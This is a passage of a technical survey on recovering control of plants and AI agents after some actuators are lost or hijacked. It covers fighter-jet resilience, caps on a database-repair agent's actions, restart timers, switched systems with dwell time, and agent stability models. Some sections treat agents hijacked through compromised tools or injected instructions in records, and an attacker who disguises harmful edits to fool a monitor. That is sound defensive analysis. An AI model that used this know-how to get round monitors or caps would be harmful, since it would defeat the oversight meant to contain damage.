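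In the scalar plant, Z is the interval from −(bū − D) to bū − D, so the theorem generalises the subtraction that gave the recoverable set. In more than one dimension, Z can be empty even if the remaining actuators are stronger in total than the lost ones, because a strong push in one direction cannot cancel a push in another.

Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems*, give the simplest version of the resulting condition. If the controller can outmatch the attacker in every direction, it can return the plant to rest from any state, provided that no mode grows exponentially. It can reach every other target as well only if no mode decays either, because decay pulls the state back toward rest and a capped controller can push against it only so hard. If Z is empty, the attacker can drive the state away even when it starts close to rest. *Actuation attacks on constrained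 linear systems* (2019) bounds the share of the input range that an attacker needs to force a plant out of a target region. This share is smaller for more unstable plants and smaller regions.

### A fighter jet that loses a control surface

Bouvier and Ornik (2020), in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, applied an earlier form of the theory to ADMIRE, a fighter-jet model from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their simplest version of the model has four inputs that control the rates of roll, pitch and yaw: the canards (small wings near the nose, which move together), the left and right elevons (flaps on the main wing) and the rudder.

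The canards affect only pitch, with a strength of 1.65 per unit of deflection. Each elevon has a strength of 1.27 in pitch, so the two together can cancel hostile canards with 0.89 left over. The rudder has a strength of 0.88 in yaw, and the elevons can produce only 0.56 against it. If one elevon is hostile, the other can cancel its roll, but doing so pitches the aircraft more than the remaining surfaces can correct. The jet can therefore withstand losing control of the canards, but not of the rudder or either elevon. In a simulation with random canard movements, a controller that measured those movements brought the roll, pitch and yaw rates from 1 radian per second to zero. A linear-quadratic regulator that did not account for the movements failed.

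These results assume a limit on the total energy of the inputs over the whole episode. Under that limit, and ignoring the plant's own drift, Bouvier and Ornik's conditions imply that a plant with n state variables needs at least 2n + 1 actuators to withstand the loss of any one of them. A plant whose state variables are three rates of turn therefore needs at least seven actuators.

A more detailed version of the jet has twelve inputs, including swivelling engine nozzles. Assuming the engine's main thrust stays under control, Bouvier and Ornik found that the jet withstands the loss of any input except the two that move the nozzles. In pitch, the nozzles have a strength of 882 per unit, compared with 13 for the strongest elevon. Restricting the nozzles to 1.4 per cent of their range lets the jet withstand the loss of any single input, though it then takes much longer to reach a target when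 undamaged. The limit can also be too tight, because without the nozzles yaw would depend mainly on the rudder, and the jet could not withstand losing it.

In their later analysis, Bouvier and Ornik capped each actuator separately and kept nine state variables. This version of the jet has growing modes, so whichever actuator it loses, there are some states from which it cannot recover. Near level flight, it retains considerable control. After losing the right outboard elevon, it can still change its roll rate by at least 1.2 radians per second within 0.2 seconds.

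Recovery that takes too long may be useless. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021) therefore compares the shortest time the intact plant needs to reach a target with the shortest time it needs after it loses some actuators and the hostile input delays it as much as possible. The measure is the smallest ratio of the first time to the second, so a value of 0.2 means that the damaged plant may take five times as long. Along a single direction without drift, if the remaining actuators have strength p and the lost ones have strength q, the delay factor is (p + q)/(p − q). The factor is nearly five for the jet's pitch after the loss of the canards, and it grows without limit as q approaches p.

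Bouvier and Ornik also calculated delays in heating three offices. A worker who opens and shuts one room's door and window at the worst moments can increase the time to reach the target temperature from 42.5 to 110.5 seconds. Someone who takes over the central heating and cooling unit can make it 4.7 times as long. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) measures the extra control energy instead of the extra time. Energy is the more relevant measure for an agent with an action budget.

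### Whether the controller can see the attack

Under the guarantees from duality, the controller's response can depend on the current hostile input but not on future ones. Bouvier and Ornik justify this by assuming that every actuator, including the lost ones, has a sensor. An AI agent might have the equivalent if a trustworthy log recorded every call to the compromised tool, but not if the tool could misreport what it had done.

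To estimate how much this knowledge helps, Bouvier and Ornik applied a standard robust-control method to the jet with lost canards. Without access to the hostile input, the method could guarantee only that the jet would come within 5.9 radians per second of its target. The jet started within 1.8, so the method did not guarantee any progress. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the robust method relies on ellipsoidal approximations and needed a different kind of input limit.

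Delays also make recovery harder. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (Bouvier, Panag and colleagues, 2023) studies a satellite whose thrusters respond with a delay, so it cannot cancel a hostile thrust as it happens. The paper's controller predicts the satellite's state and acts on the prediction.

Padmanabhan and Ornik (2026), in *Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems*, describe a controller that does not need to observe the hostile input. It measures the state, applies a constant correction for half of the available time, measures again, corrects for half of what remains, and so on. Each correction makes up for whatever the attacker did in the previous interval. In simulation, the jet with lost canards came to rest at the planned 20 seconds from a roll rate of 5.13 radians per second,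 despite nonlinear wind effects. But their proof requires a certain constant to be below 2, and for this simulation it is above 5, so the theorem does not cover the jet's recovery, which is evidence from only one simulation. Padmanabhan and Ornik also warn that real systems may not meet the conditions.

### A kick and a hijack

In all these models, the controller keeps some actuators and uses them to counter the attack throughout. When an AI agent is fully hijacked, the attacker controls all its actions for a while, and the agent can start to repair the damage only afterwards. The database with D = 0 is enough to compare a hijacking with a sudden external perturbation, or kick. The calculations below keep a = 0.5 per hour and b = 1, and count records in thousands.

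The recoverable limit is now bū/a, so the agent can repair a kick that spoils k records at once only if

ū > ak/b.

Now suppose that an attacker hijacks the agent while the database is clean and makes it spoil records at the full rate ū for a time T. The count reaches

(bū/a)·(exp(aT) − 1).

When the agent is itself again, it can recover only if this count is below bū/a. The factor bū/a appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves exp(aT) < 2, or

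T < ln 2/a.

For the database this is 1.39 hours whatever the cap, because a higher cap strengthens the attack and the later repair in the same proportion. The repair time does not depend on the cap either. After a one-hour hijack, the agent needs 2.09 hours at full strength to clear the database.

The same independence holds for any linear plant that starts at rest and has no other disturbance, because the recoverable set and the set of states an attacker can reach in time T both scale with the cap.

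### Adding a point of no return

The cap matters again if some harm is irreversible. Suppose that another program sends out thousands of false invoices as soon as X records are wrong. To keep a hijack of length T from reaching that point, the cap must satisfy

ū < aX/(b(exp(aT) − 1)).

Together with the condition for the kick, this gives a usable range:

ak/b < ū < aX/(b(exp(aT) − 1)).

For a kick of 4,000 records, a boundary at 10,000 and a hijack of one hour, the cap must be between 2,000 and about 7,700 repairs per hour. The table shows what happens with caps inside and outside this range.

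| Cap (thousand per hour) | Kicks the agent can repair (thousand) | Wrong records after a one-hour hijack (thousand) | Time for a hijack to reach the boundary (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | below 4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | below 8 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 7.7 | below 10 | just under 10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | below 10 | boundary already crossed | 0.8 |

The range is empty when k·(exp(aT) − 1) ≥ X, which for these numbers means a hijack of at least 2.5 hours. But a hijack of more than 1.39 hours leaves damage that the agent cannot repair at any cap. If the hijack lasts between 1.39 and 2.5 hours, a suitable cap can still prevent the false invoices during the hijack, but someone else has to finish the repair.

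A two-hour hijack at a cap of 2,500 records per hour leaves about 8,600 wrong records, and the agent can reverse the growth only below 5,000. If nobody acts, the count reaches 10,000 after another 18 minutes. If the agent repairs at full strength, the count takes 40 minutes to reach 10,000, which gives an administrator with stronger tools 22 more minutes to step in.

The analysis so far assumes that the kick and the hijack happen separately, so its range of caps can give false confidence if an attacker can do both. Such an attacker would do best to spoil the records first and then hijack the agent that would have repaired them. If a one-hour hijack immediately follows a kick of 4,000 records, the cap would have to be above 9,400 for the agent to recover and below 2,600 to avoid the boundary, so no cap works. In general, some cap works against the combination only if the kick k is less than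 X·(2·exp(−aT) − 1), which here is about 2,100 records.

### What a cap buys

The case for caps is strongest when errors fade by themselves. If x′ = −αx + bu with α > 0, an attacker limited by a cap ū can never push the state beyond bū/α, however long the hijack lasts. Any cap below αX/b therefore keeps the state from reaching the boundary X. The agent can still recover from any sudden disturbance that does not itself cross the boundary, though more slowly.

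Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, developed this idea for linear plants with several variables. They compute an ellipsoid that contains every state an attacker could reach, then choose the loosest limits that keep the ellipsoid clear of the dangerous states. In their example, three vehicles drive at 60 kilometres per hour, one metre apart, and an attacker sends false acceleration commands after 25 seconds. Two of the vehicles collide when the limits are about 1 metre per second squared. Lowering the limits to about 0.2 prevents any attack through those commands from causing a collision, but the vehicles take longer to settle at the desired speed.

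Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set is unbounded if the plant is unstable. In the database, a hijack that never ends crosses any boundary at any cap above zero, and a lower cap only delays the crossing. Halving the cap from 4,000 to 2,000 delays it by 53 minutes, and no halving can delay it by more than 83. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly someone would notice the hijack. Either way, at a cap of 2,000 the agent can no longer repair a kick of 4,000 records, which it could clear in about an hour and a half at a cap of 4,000. If monitoring takes a day to catch the hijack, the lower cap removes this ability to repair without preventing the irreversible harm.

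Since the length of a hijack decides whether the agent can recover, one defense is to limit that length directly. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a hardware timer that an attacker cannot reach to restart the controller from read-only memory. After each restart, the software disconnects from outside networks and calculates when the next restart must happen. It chooses a time that keeps the plant within its constraints until that restart is complete, even if an attacker takes full control as soon as the connections reopen. The plant must also still be in a state from which a simple safety controller can return it to a region where that controller can keep it safe. If the plant is too close to a boundary for any restart time to meet these conditions, the safety controller stays in charge until there is enough margin.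 Abdi and colleagues tested the design against emulated attacks on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system.

The restart uses up some of the available time. If the database agent does nothing for a time R while it restarts, it can recover only from hijacks shorter than ln(1 + exp(−aR))/a. A one-hour restart reduces the limit from 83 to 57 minutes, again at any cap. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) calculates such time limits for several protective designs. One design uses redundant controllers with differently built software, so that an intrusion crashes at least one controller and triggers a restoration. In the worst case the attacker has two control cycles and the restoration takes two more, so the plant must tolerate four disrupted cycles. It also needs enough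 normal operation between attacks to regain its margin.

### Limiting harm more tightly than repair

An obvious compromise is to use two caps, a low one ū_h for harmful actions and a high one ū_r for corrective actions. The condition for repairing a kick then involves only ū_r, and the condition for staying short of the boundary involves only ū_h. The longest hijack from which the agent can recover also increases, from ln 2/a to

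ln(1 + ū_r/ū_h)/a.

With ū_h = 1 and ū_r = 10, the agent could recover from a hijack of up to 4.8 hours without a boundary. A boundary at 10,000 records reduces this limit to 3.6 hours. The agent can also repair any kick below the boundary, and no single cap achieves both results.

Something must decide which actions are corrective, and this is difficult because an edit that replaces a wrong address with the right one looks just like an edit that does the reverse. A monitor that can tell them apart must have the right address, so it could make most of the repairs itself. An action may also help one part of the plant and harm another, as when the jet's remaining elevon stops a roll but causes a violent pitch.

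The attacker gains when the monitor misclassifies harmful edits as repairs. If this happens to a random tenth of the harmful edits, the attacker's average rate rises from 1,000 to 1,900 per hour, and the time to the boundary falls from 3.6 to 2.6 hours. If the attacker learns to disguise every harmful edit, it gets the full 10,000 per hour and reaches the boundary in 49 minutes, compared with 97 minutes under a single cap of 4,000. Two caps are therefore worse than one moderate cap if an attacker can reliably fool the monitor.

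Designers can avoid judging individual actions by letting a controller that is harder to attack take larger actions. In the vehicle example by Kafash and colleagues, the tight limits apply only to commands that depend on the communication network. Their model sets no limit on the basic controller, which uses radar or lidar to keep its distance. In the design by Abdi and colleagues, the safety controller can act while the outside connections are off. The approach works only if the trusted controller receives true measurements, and Abdi and colleagues state that their guarantee fails if an attacker can jam the sensors.

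For the database, the equivalent would be a separate repair agent with a high cap that reads only the records and a protected backup, not web pages or messages. Even that agent is vulnerable if an attacker can write instructions into the records, because it has to read damaged records to repair them.

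## Switched linear systems with limited inputs

So far, each plant has followed a single equation throughout. Many real plants change their behaviour while a controller is at work. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a car, which responds to its throttle differently in each gear. In the same way, a database may spread errors faster during business hours than at night. A switched linear system is a plant with several linear behaviours, called modes, of which one is active at a time. If the agent has a policy for each mode and a cap on its actions, the state moves from one step to the next by

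x(t+1) = A_σ x(t) + B_σ sat(K_σ x(t)),

where σ is the number of the mode active at time t and K_σ is the policy for that mode. Control engineers also use "mode" for the growing and decaying patterns of motion within one linear system. In this section a mode is always one of the plant's behaviours, and the patterns of motion are called patterns.

### Two stable modes can make an unstable plant

Suppose that a company's database has a billing table with p wrong records and a shipping table with q. In the first mode, a job rebuilds the shipping table from the billing table, which creates two wrong shipping records for each wrong billing record. It then restores the billing table from a clean backup. In the second mode, the tables swap roles:

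first mode: (p, q) → (0, 2p)
second mode: (p, q) → (2q, 0).

Either mode alone cleans the database in two steps. Starting from 10 wrong billing records, the first mode produces 20 wrong shipping records, then removes them in the next step by rebuilding the shipping table from a clean billing table. But if the modes alternate at every step, the 10 wrong billing records become 20 wrong shipping records, then 40 wrong billing records, then 80 wrong shipping records. Each step doubles the errors and moves them to the other table, and neither mode runs for the second consecutive step that would remove them. If each mode runs for at least two steps at a time, the errors disappear.

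The example in Dehghan (2014), *Domain of attraction of saturated switched systems under dwell-time switching*, behaves similarly. It has two state variables and two modes, each with its own policy. Near the target, where the cap has no effect, the state eventually shrinks to about 75 per cent of its size per step in one mode and to 46 per cent in the other. But if the modes alternate at every step, a state of (1, 0.72) moves to (1.28, −1.37) and then to (1.70, 1.23), 1.7 times its original distance from the target. If they alternate every two steps, the state shrinks to 57 per cent of its size every four steps.

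Checking each mode separately therefore proves little about the switched plant. Shorten and colleagues review results showing that some forms of the stability question are computationally intractable and that no algorithm can settle others.

### Who chooses the switches

The agent's ability to recover depends on whether the designer, an outside clock or an opponent controls the switching between modes. Suppose the database with continuously spreading errors, no outside push and b = 1 has a quiet mode, where errors spread at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and a busy mode, where they spread at 1 per hour. If the designer chooses the mode, the database can stay in the quiet mode, and the agent can recover from any error count below ū/0.5 = 2ū. An opponent would keep the database in the busy mode, which lowers the limit to ū.

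If a clock alternates the modes every hour, the limit lies in between. A repair made at time t cancels exp(−g(t)) of an original error, where g(t) is the spreading rate added up over the time until then. The agent can therefore recover from x₀ wrong records if

x₀ < ū ∫ exp(−g(t)) dt,

with the integral running over all future time.

| What sets the mode | Recoverable backlog at 2,000 repairs per hour | At 1,000 repairs per hour |
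|---|---|---|
| Designer | below 4,000 | below 2,000 |
| Clock, quiet hour first | below 3,010 | below 1,510 |
| Clock, busy hour first | below 2,370 | below 1,190 |
| Opponent | below 2,000 | below 1,000 |

For this plant, giving an opponent control of the switches does as much harm as halving the cap. With more than one state variable, control of the switches can matter far more. Suppose the database has two tables but can run only one cleaning job at a time. Each step, the running job halves the errors in its own table, while errors in the other table grow by 20 per cent. Running the same job forever lets the other table's errors grow without limit. Alternating the jobs cuts each table's errors to 0.5 × 1.2 = 60 per cent of their previous level every two steps, whatever the starting count and even if the agent makes no repairs.

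Choosing the mode is thus also an action, and a cap on the size of repairs does not limit it. In this example, an agent that controls the schedule can recover from any state, even with a very low cap. If an attacker controls the schedule instead, the cap does not limit the attacker. Some models of AI agents treat the choice of a tool as this kind of switch.

### How slowly must the plant switch?

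For a plant whose modes are each stable under their own policies, engineers usually look for a limit on the frequency of switching. The dwell time is the least time the plant stays in a mode. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relax this requirement so that the plant may sometimes switch faster. The average dwell time is τ if the number N of switches in any period of length T satisfies

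N ≤ N₀ + T/τ.

The number N₀, called the chatter bound, allows for short bursts of faster switching.

The proof uses multiple Lyapunov functions, one V_i for each mode i, to measure the state's distance from the target. While mode i is active, V_i must fall at a rate of at least λ, so after a time t it is at most exp(−λt) times its initial value. When the system switches from mode i to mode j, the proof switches from V_i to V_j, which may be larger at the same state. The number μ is the largest factor by which the value can jump, so V_j ≤ μV_i at every state and for every pair of modes.

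After a time T with N switches, the current Lyapunov function has a value of at most

μᴺ · exp(−λT) · V(0).

Inserting the limit on N gives

μ^(N₀) · exp((ln μ/τ − λ)T) · V(0).

This tends to zero if τ > ln μ/λ. Papers often write the condition as τ ≥ ln μ/λ, but at equality the argument shows only that V remains bounded. Hespanha and Morse write the decay rate as 2λ₀, so in their notation the threshold is ln μ/(2λ₀). If one function works for all modes, μ is 1, the threshold is zero, and the plant may switch arbitrarily often.

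For the billing and shipping tables, one choice of Lyapunov functions is V₁ = 8p² + q² and V₂ = p² + 8q². One step in the first mode turns V₁ into 4p², at most half its former value, so λ = ln 2 per step. The two functions differ by a factor of at most μ = 8, so the dwell-time threshold is ln 8/ln 2 = 3 steps. Replacing both eights with 64 gives λ = ln 16 and μ = 64, which lowers the threshold to 1.5 steps, so a dwell time of two steps is enough. The plant is the same in both calculations, so a long required dwell time may come from a poor choice of Lyapunov functions.

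Without a cap, the chatter bound only multiplies V by a constant and does not affect whether the state returns. If there is a cap and the plant has growing patterns, V falls only within a limited region, and a burst of switches can carry the state out of it. To be safe, the agent must start with V smaller than the region's limit by a factor of μ^(N₀). Because V grows with the square of distance, each extra switch allowed in a burst halves the permitted starting distance when μ = 4. An opponent who can cause a few rapid switches may therefore prevent recovery even if the average switching rate over the day looks harmless.

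Slow switching can also do harm. Hespanha and Morse developed their result for a supervisor that tries several controllers when the right one for the plant is unknown. With a fixed dwell time, it would have to keep a bad controller until that time ended, and the state of a nonlinear plant could diverge to infinity first. Their supervisor instead changes controllers only when another's error score is smaller than the current one's by a factor of at least 1 + h. They prove that this makes switching slow on average, even when noise keeps it going indefinitely.

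### Certifying a region with a minimum dwell time

Dehghan's method certifies a region for a capped plant with a dwell time of τ steps. It doesn't use μ or λ. Write F_i(x) = A_i x + B_i sat(K_i x) for one step in mode i, F_i^τ(x) for τ such steps in a row, and V_i(x) = xᵀP_i x for the mode's Lyapunov function. The two conditions are

V_i(F_i(x)) < V_i(x) for every mode i,
V_j(F_i^τ(x)) < V_i(x) for every pair of different modes i and j.

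The first condition makes V_i fall at every step in mode i. The second requires that, after τ steps in mode i, the next mode's function is lower than V_i was when the stay began. If the stay lasts longer than τ steps, the first condition covers the extra steps. The values at the switching times therefore form a decreasing sequence, even though V may rise in between.

The second condition is hard to check because of nested saturations. Two steps in mode i lead to

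F_i²(x) = A_i F_i(x) + B_i sat(K_i F_i(x)),

and F_i(x) already contains a saturation. After τ steps there are τ saturations, one inside another. Dehghan applies the convex-hull description to each layer, with a separate gentle policy H₁, H₂, …, H_τ that respects the cap. For one input and two steps, the state then lies among four linear expressions (the index i is left out):

- (A + BK)²x, if neither action uses a gentle policy
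- A(A + BK)x + BH₂x, if only the second does
- (A + BK)(A + BH₁)x, if only the first does
- A(A + BH₁)x + BH₂x, if both do.

H₂ multiplies the starting state x, not the state after one step, so no expression contains a product of two unknown gentle policies. A change of variables then turns the conditions into linear matrix inequalities. But each further step doubles the number of expressions. For two modes and one input, there are 4 + 2^(τ+1) + 2τ inequalities in total.

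The next table gives Dehghan's results for the example plant with a cap of 1. The third column applies the scaling law for a fixed policy, under which halving the cap quarters each area. The last column gives results for an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, which uses μ and λ.

| Dwell time (steps) | Certified area | Certified area at half the cap | Matrix inequalities | Area certified by the earlier method |
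|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.372 | 0.343 | 16 | none |
| 3 | 3.308 | 0.827 | 26 | none |
| 4 | 5.788 | 1.447 | 44 | none |
| 5 | 7.143 | 1.786 | 78 | 1.131 |
| 8 | 10.316 | 2.579 | 532 | 3.331 |

Raising the dwell time from two steps to five makes the certified area about five times as large. Even with the cap halved, the area at a dwell time of five is larger than the area at the full cap and a dwell time of two. Raising the dwell time from five steps to eight adds less than 50% to the area, while the number of inequalities rises almost sevenfold.

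The certified region is the overlap of two ellipses, one for each mode. A path that starts in the overlap may leave it temporarily but stays within one ellipse or the other. In Dehghan's sample run, the state is outside the overlap after the first and third steps. If an agent must never leave a safe set, that set has to contain both ellipses, not just their overlap.

These are the areas of certified regions, and the true regions of attraction may be larger. The true region cannot shrink as the dwell time rises, because every switching pattern that meets a longer dwell time also meets a shorter one. But some of the growth in the table may come from the extra gentle policies, which make the proof more flexible.

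The plant's equations give an upper limit on the area of the region from which the agent can recover. Without control, the state grows by an average of about 16 per cent per step in the first mode and 14 per cent in the second. Any dwell time allows the plant to stay in the first mode forever, and in that case capped actions can bring it back from an area of about 38. For a dwell time of eight steps, the true area is therefore between 10.3, the area certified at the full cap, and about 38. Halving the cap lowers the upper limit to about 9.5. Because this is less than 10.3, the agent loses the ability to recover from some states, whatever policy it uses.

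### Growing patterns and controllers with memory

Dehghan's policies have access to the whole state. *Hybrid Control of ADT Switched Linear Systems subject to Actuator Saturation* (Wu and Yuan, 2026) covers plants whose controller receives only some measurements and keeps an internal memory to make up for the rest. ("ADT" stands for average dwell time.) The plants' modes may contain exponentially growing patterns, as both modes in the paper's example do.

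At each switch from mode i to mode j, Wu and Yuan's controller multiplies its memory by a matrix Δ_ij. V depends on both the plant's physical state, which cannot jump, and the controller's memory, which can, so a well-chosen reset limits the jump in V at the switch. Leaving the memory unchanged is one of the permitted resets, so allowing resets cannot make the switching condition harder to meet. The reset depends on both the old mode and the new one, whereas earlier designs typically used only the new one. Including the reset also turns the design into a set of linear matrix inequalities.

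The designer chooses λ and μ in advance, and the software searches for the controller that best suppresses disturbances, meaning the one with the smallest γ. This number is an upper bound on the size of the plant's output relative to the size of the disturbance, with later output counting for less.

| λ (per second) | μ | Required average dwell time (seconds) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4 | 24.5 | 1.70 |
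| 0.05 | 3.8 | 26.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 28.7 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 2.05 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 13.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.12 | 4.0 | 11.6 | 1.51 |
| 0.12 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 0.49 |

For a given λ, a larger μ requires slower switching and gives better suppression. At λ = 0.10, waiting 14 per cent longer between switches reduces γ to a sixth of its value. If μ is too small, no solution exists. Wu and Yuan attribute this to the limit on jumps at a switch and the need to keep the state where the description of the saturation is valid. A rapid rise in γ as μ falls is a sign that the design is near this point. The plant may still be able to recover when no solution exists, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

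Faster switching can sometimes be allowed without weakening disturbance suppression. The setting λ = 0.12 and μ = 4.4 allows faster switching than λ = 0.10 and μ = 4.2 and suppresses disturbances slightly better. A designer should therefore search over both λ and μ.

The cap appears in these conditions only in the ratio ū/s, where s² is the largest total energy of the disturbance. When the cap is halved, the same controller design, dwell time and γ remain available only if s² falls to a quarter of its original value.

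Wu and Yuan state that their controller recovers from anywhere in the overlap of the modes' ellipsoids under any switching with a sufficient average dwell time. Their proof does not rule out that an early burst of switches, each of which may multiply V by μ, takes the state outside the region where the description of the saturation is valid. The guarantee therefore needs either a minimum dwell time or a smaller starting region that excludes states near the edge. Their simulation is a mild test of this, since it starts at rest, applies one short pulse and includes five switches in 70 seconds. The average interval is 14.0 seconds, just above the required 13.9, because a long final stay in one mode offsets the 12-second intervals in the middle of the run.

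Wu and Yuan also warn that the method can produce excessively large controller gains. Even after they added limits, the controller for one mode had entries above a million, and part of its memory reacted within about ten microseconds. Electronics may be able to react that fast, but an agent that acts every few seconds could not.

### When an opponent chooses

If an opponent may switch the plant at every step, a dwell time offers no protection. Benzaouia, Saydy and Akhrif, in *Stability and Control Synthesis of Switched Systems Subject to Actuator Saturation*, require instead that one step in any mode i lowers the Lyapunov function whichever mode comes next:

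V_j(F_i(x)) < V_i(x) for all i and j, including i = j.

This is Dehghan's pair of conditions with τ = 1. No Lyapunov functions can satisfy these conditions for Dehghan's plant and policies, because alternating the modes at every step makes the state grow. Benzaouia and colleagues choose the policies as well as the Lyapunov functions. For a plant with similar matrices, they found policies and a region from which the state returns under every switching sequence. A plant that is vulnerable to fast switching under one set of policies may therefore be safe under another.

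The drawback is a small certified region, which Benzaouia and colleagues say could be very conservative. In their example, the gentle policies came out almost the same as the actual ones, so the region hardly extends beyond the states where the cap has no effect. Dehghan, Ong and Chen, in *Enlarging Domain of Attraction of Switched Linear Systems*, show how much the method of proof can shrink the certified region. They enlarge a small region step by step, as Alamo and colleagues did for a single linear system, but add a state only if every mode leads from it into the region found so far. They prove that the final region contains every region that the convex-hull method can certify. In their example, its area is 3.21 times that of the overlapping ellipses for the same plant, policies and cap, and the computation took less than a second.

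A certified region can never be larger than the recoverable set, which gives a check on published results. Ma and Yang's *Output Feedback Stabilization for Switched Systems Subject to Saturation Nonlinearity* reports a much larger region for the plant of Benzaouia and colleagues, using a different type of controller. The reported optimal value corresponds to an ellipse that extends to about 3,470 in the first state variable. But the plant's first mode has only growing patterns, and with actions capped at 1, the plant cannot recover in that mode if the variable exceeds about 3.5. An opponent could keep the plant in this mode, so the reported region cannot be right. The ellipse plotted in the paper is a thousand times narrower, but it also contains states from which the plant cannot recover in the first mode.

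All these results assume that the controller knows the current mode at each step, though it cannot predict the next one. An agent, however, might take several actions before noticing that a website now behaves differently. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, study controllers that learn of a switch late but have no cap on the size of their inputs. They prove that the system returns to the target if the delays are short enough and the average dwell time is long enough.

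A rough calculation shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose that the controller uses the wrong policy for a time δ after each switch and that V grows at a rate of up to r during that time. The required average dwell time then rises from ln μ/λ to

(ln μ + (λ + r)δ)/λ.

With μ = 4, λ = 0.1 per second and r = 0.1 per second, a delay of two seconds raises the required dwell time between switches from 13.9 to 17.9 seconds. If inputs are capped, the state must also not grow so much during the delay that it leaves the region where the correct policy works.

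### When the designer chooses

If the designer controls the switches, the individual modes do not have to be stable. Lu and Lin (2008), in *Design of Switched Linear Systems in the Presence of Actuator Saturation*, start from several linear plants with capped policies that may fail on their own. They search for a switching rule that returns the state to its target from as large a certified region as possible. In their simulations, this region extends well beyond the states in which no action reaches the cap. Benzaouia and colleagues found the opposite in their example, where the proof had to cover an opponent's choices.

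*Analysis and Design of Switched Linear Systems*, by Lv, Lin and Fang, applies the approach to disturbances. Its rule assigns a matrix Q_i to each mode and activates the mode for which xᵀQ_i x is largest, so the state x determines when the plant switches. In one example, the state would grow exponentially if the plant stayed in either mode, even with that mode's policy and no cap on the input. Under the rule, a state that starts at zero remains bounded for every disturbance with total energy up to 2.93. The guarantee does not cover certain cases in which the plant switches back and forth endlessly along the boundary between two modes.

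Switching between two policies can help even if the plant has only one behaviour. In the second example of Lv and colleagues, switching lowered the bound on the output relative to the disturbance by about a third, from about 0.175 for the better policy alone to about 0.119. In a simulation with one strong pulse, switching reduced the energy of the output by only about 5 per cent.

*Local and Global Stabilization of Switched Linear Systems With Actuator Saturation* (Hou, Li and Lin, 2023) extends the theory to recovery from every state. Far from the target, a capped action is negligible compared with the plant's own motion, so if the modes have growing patterns, recovery there must come mostly from switching between modes, as in the example of the two cleaning jobs. If the same pattern grows in every mode, switching cannot remove it, and the recoverable set remains bounded.

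### What anti-windup adds

A cap can also make a controller with a memory overshoot its target. Suppose a purchasing agent must make up a warehouse's shortfall of 1,000 units but may order at most 100 units per day. Each day it adds the current shortfall to a running total, then orders half of the shortfall plus a fiftieth of the total. The cap cuts its order every day for ten days. By then the shortfall is gone, but the running total has reached 5,500, so the formula still gives an order of 110 units the next day. The agent keeps ordering until the warehouse has a surplus of about 190 units. Engineers call this build-up of the running total windup.

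An anti-windup compensator feeds the part of the request that the cap cut off, u − sat(u), back into the controller's memory. When the cap cuts nothing, this signal is zero and the controller behaves as it would without the compensator. A simple version leaves the running total unchanged on any day when the cap cuts the order. With this rule, the purchasing agent's surplus peaks at about 6 units.

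In a switched plant, a memory distorted in one mode also affects the policy in the next, so a switch soon after a long period at the cap is especially risky. *Anti-windup strategies for discrete-time switched systems subject to input saturation* gives ways to design compensators, some with their own memory, that make the certified region as large as possible, both for arbitrary switching and for switching that the designer controls. Zhang, Li and Zhao (2017), in *Stability Analysis and Anti-windup Design of Switched Systems with Actuator Saturation*, choose the switching rule and the compensator together to enlarge this region. Wu and Yuan's controller resets at each switch and also receives the part of its request that the cap cut off.

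Anti-windup changes only the policy, so it can enlarge the region of attraction but not the recoverable set.

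## Formal models that treat AI agents as switched systems

A coding agent that repairs a program may edit a file directly, run a refactoring tool or hand part of the job to a second agent. Each choice changes how the program responds to the agent's next step. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, by Eslami and Yu, treats such choices as switches between modes and derives stability conditions for AI agents. In their model, the agent sets the mode while running, based on its own memory and observations, so the switching rule is part of the system under study. Most work on switched systems instead assumes that a designer, a clock or an opponent sets the mode.

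They distinguish five levels of agency by what the agent may change during operation. Each level includes the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the agent may change | Resulting system | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed | Applies one repair rule |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Varies over time | Takes notes and adjusts to the codebase |
| 3 | Its tool or strategy, from a given list | Switched | Edits by hand or runs a refactoring tool |
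| 4 | How the parts of its workflow connect | Switched, with changes of structure | Adds a testing step |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of its controllers | As in level 4, with a design that evolves | Rewrites a module instead of fixing it |

### One margin for adaptation, delay and switching

Eslami and Yu give each mode a Lyapunov function V. It falls at a rate of at least λ while the agent keeps its parameters, goals and tools fixed and acts without delay. Every power that the agent uses can slow this fall. With the symbols adapted to those used above, their main theorem says that the state returns to its target exponentially fast if

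λ > Lρ + Mη + βδ + ln μ₁/τ₁ + ln μ₂/τ₂.

Here ρ is the maximum rate at which the agent adapts its parameters, and η is the maximum rate at which it revises its goals and designs. L and M measure how sensitive V is to these changes. δ is the longest total delay from sensing, reasoning and tool calls, and β is the penalty per second of delay. The last two terms come from the dwell-time argument for switched systems, applied once to changes of tool (jump factor μ₁, average dwell time τ₁) and once to changes of workflow (μ₂ and τ₂).

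All five terms use up part of the same margin λ, so an agent that takes longer to reason before each step must also change tools less often. If different agents control different terms, none of them can check the condition alone.

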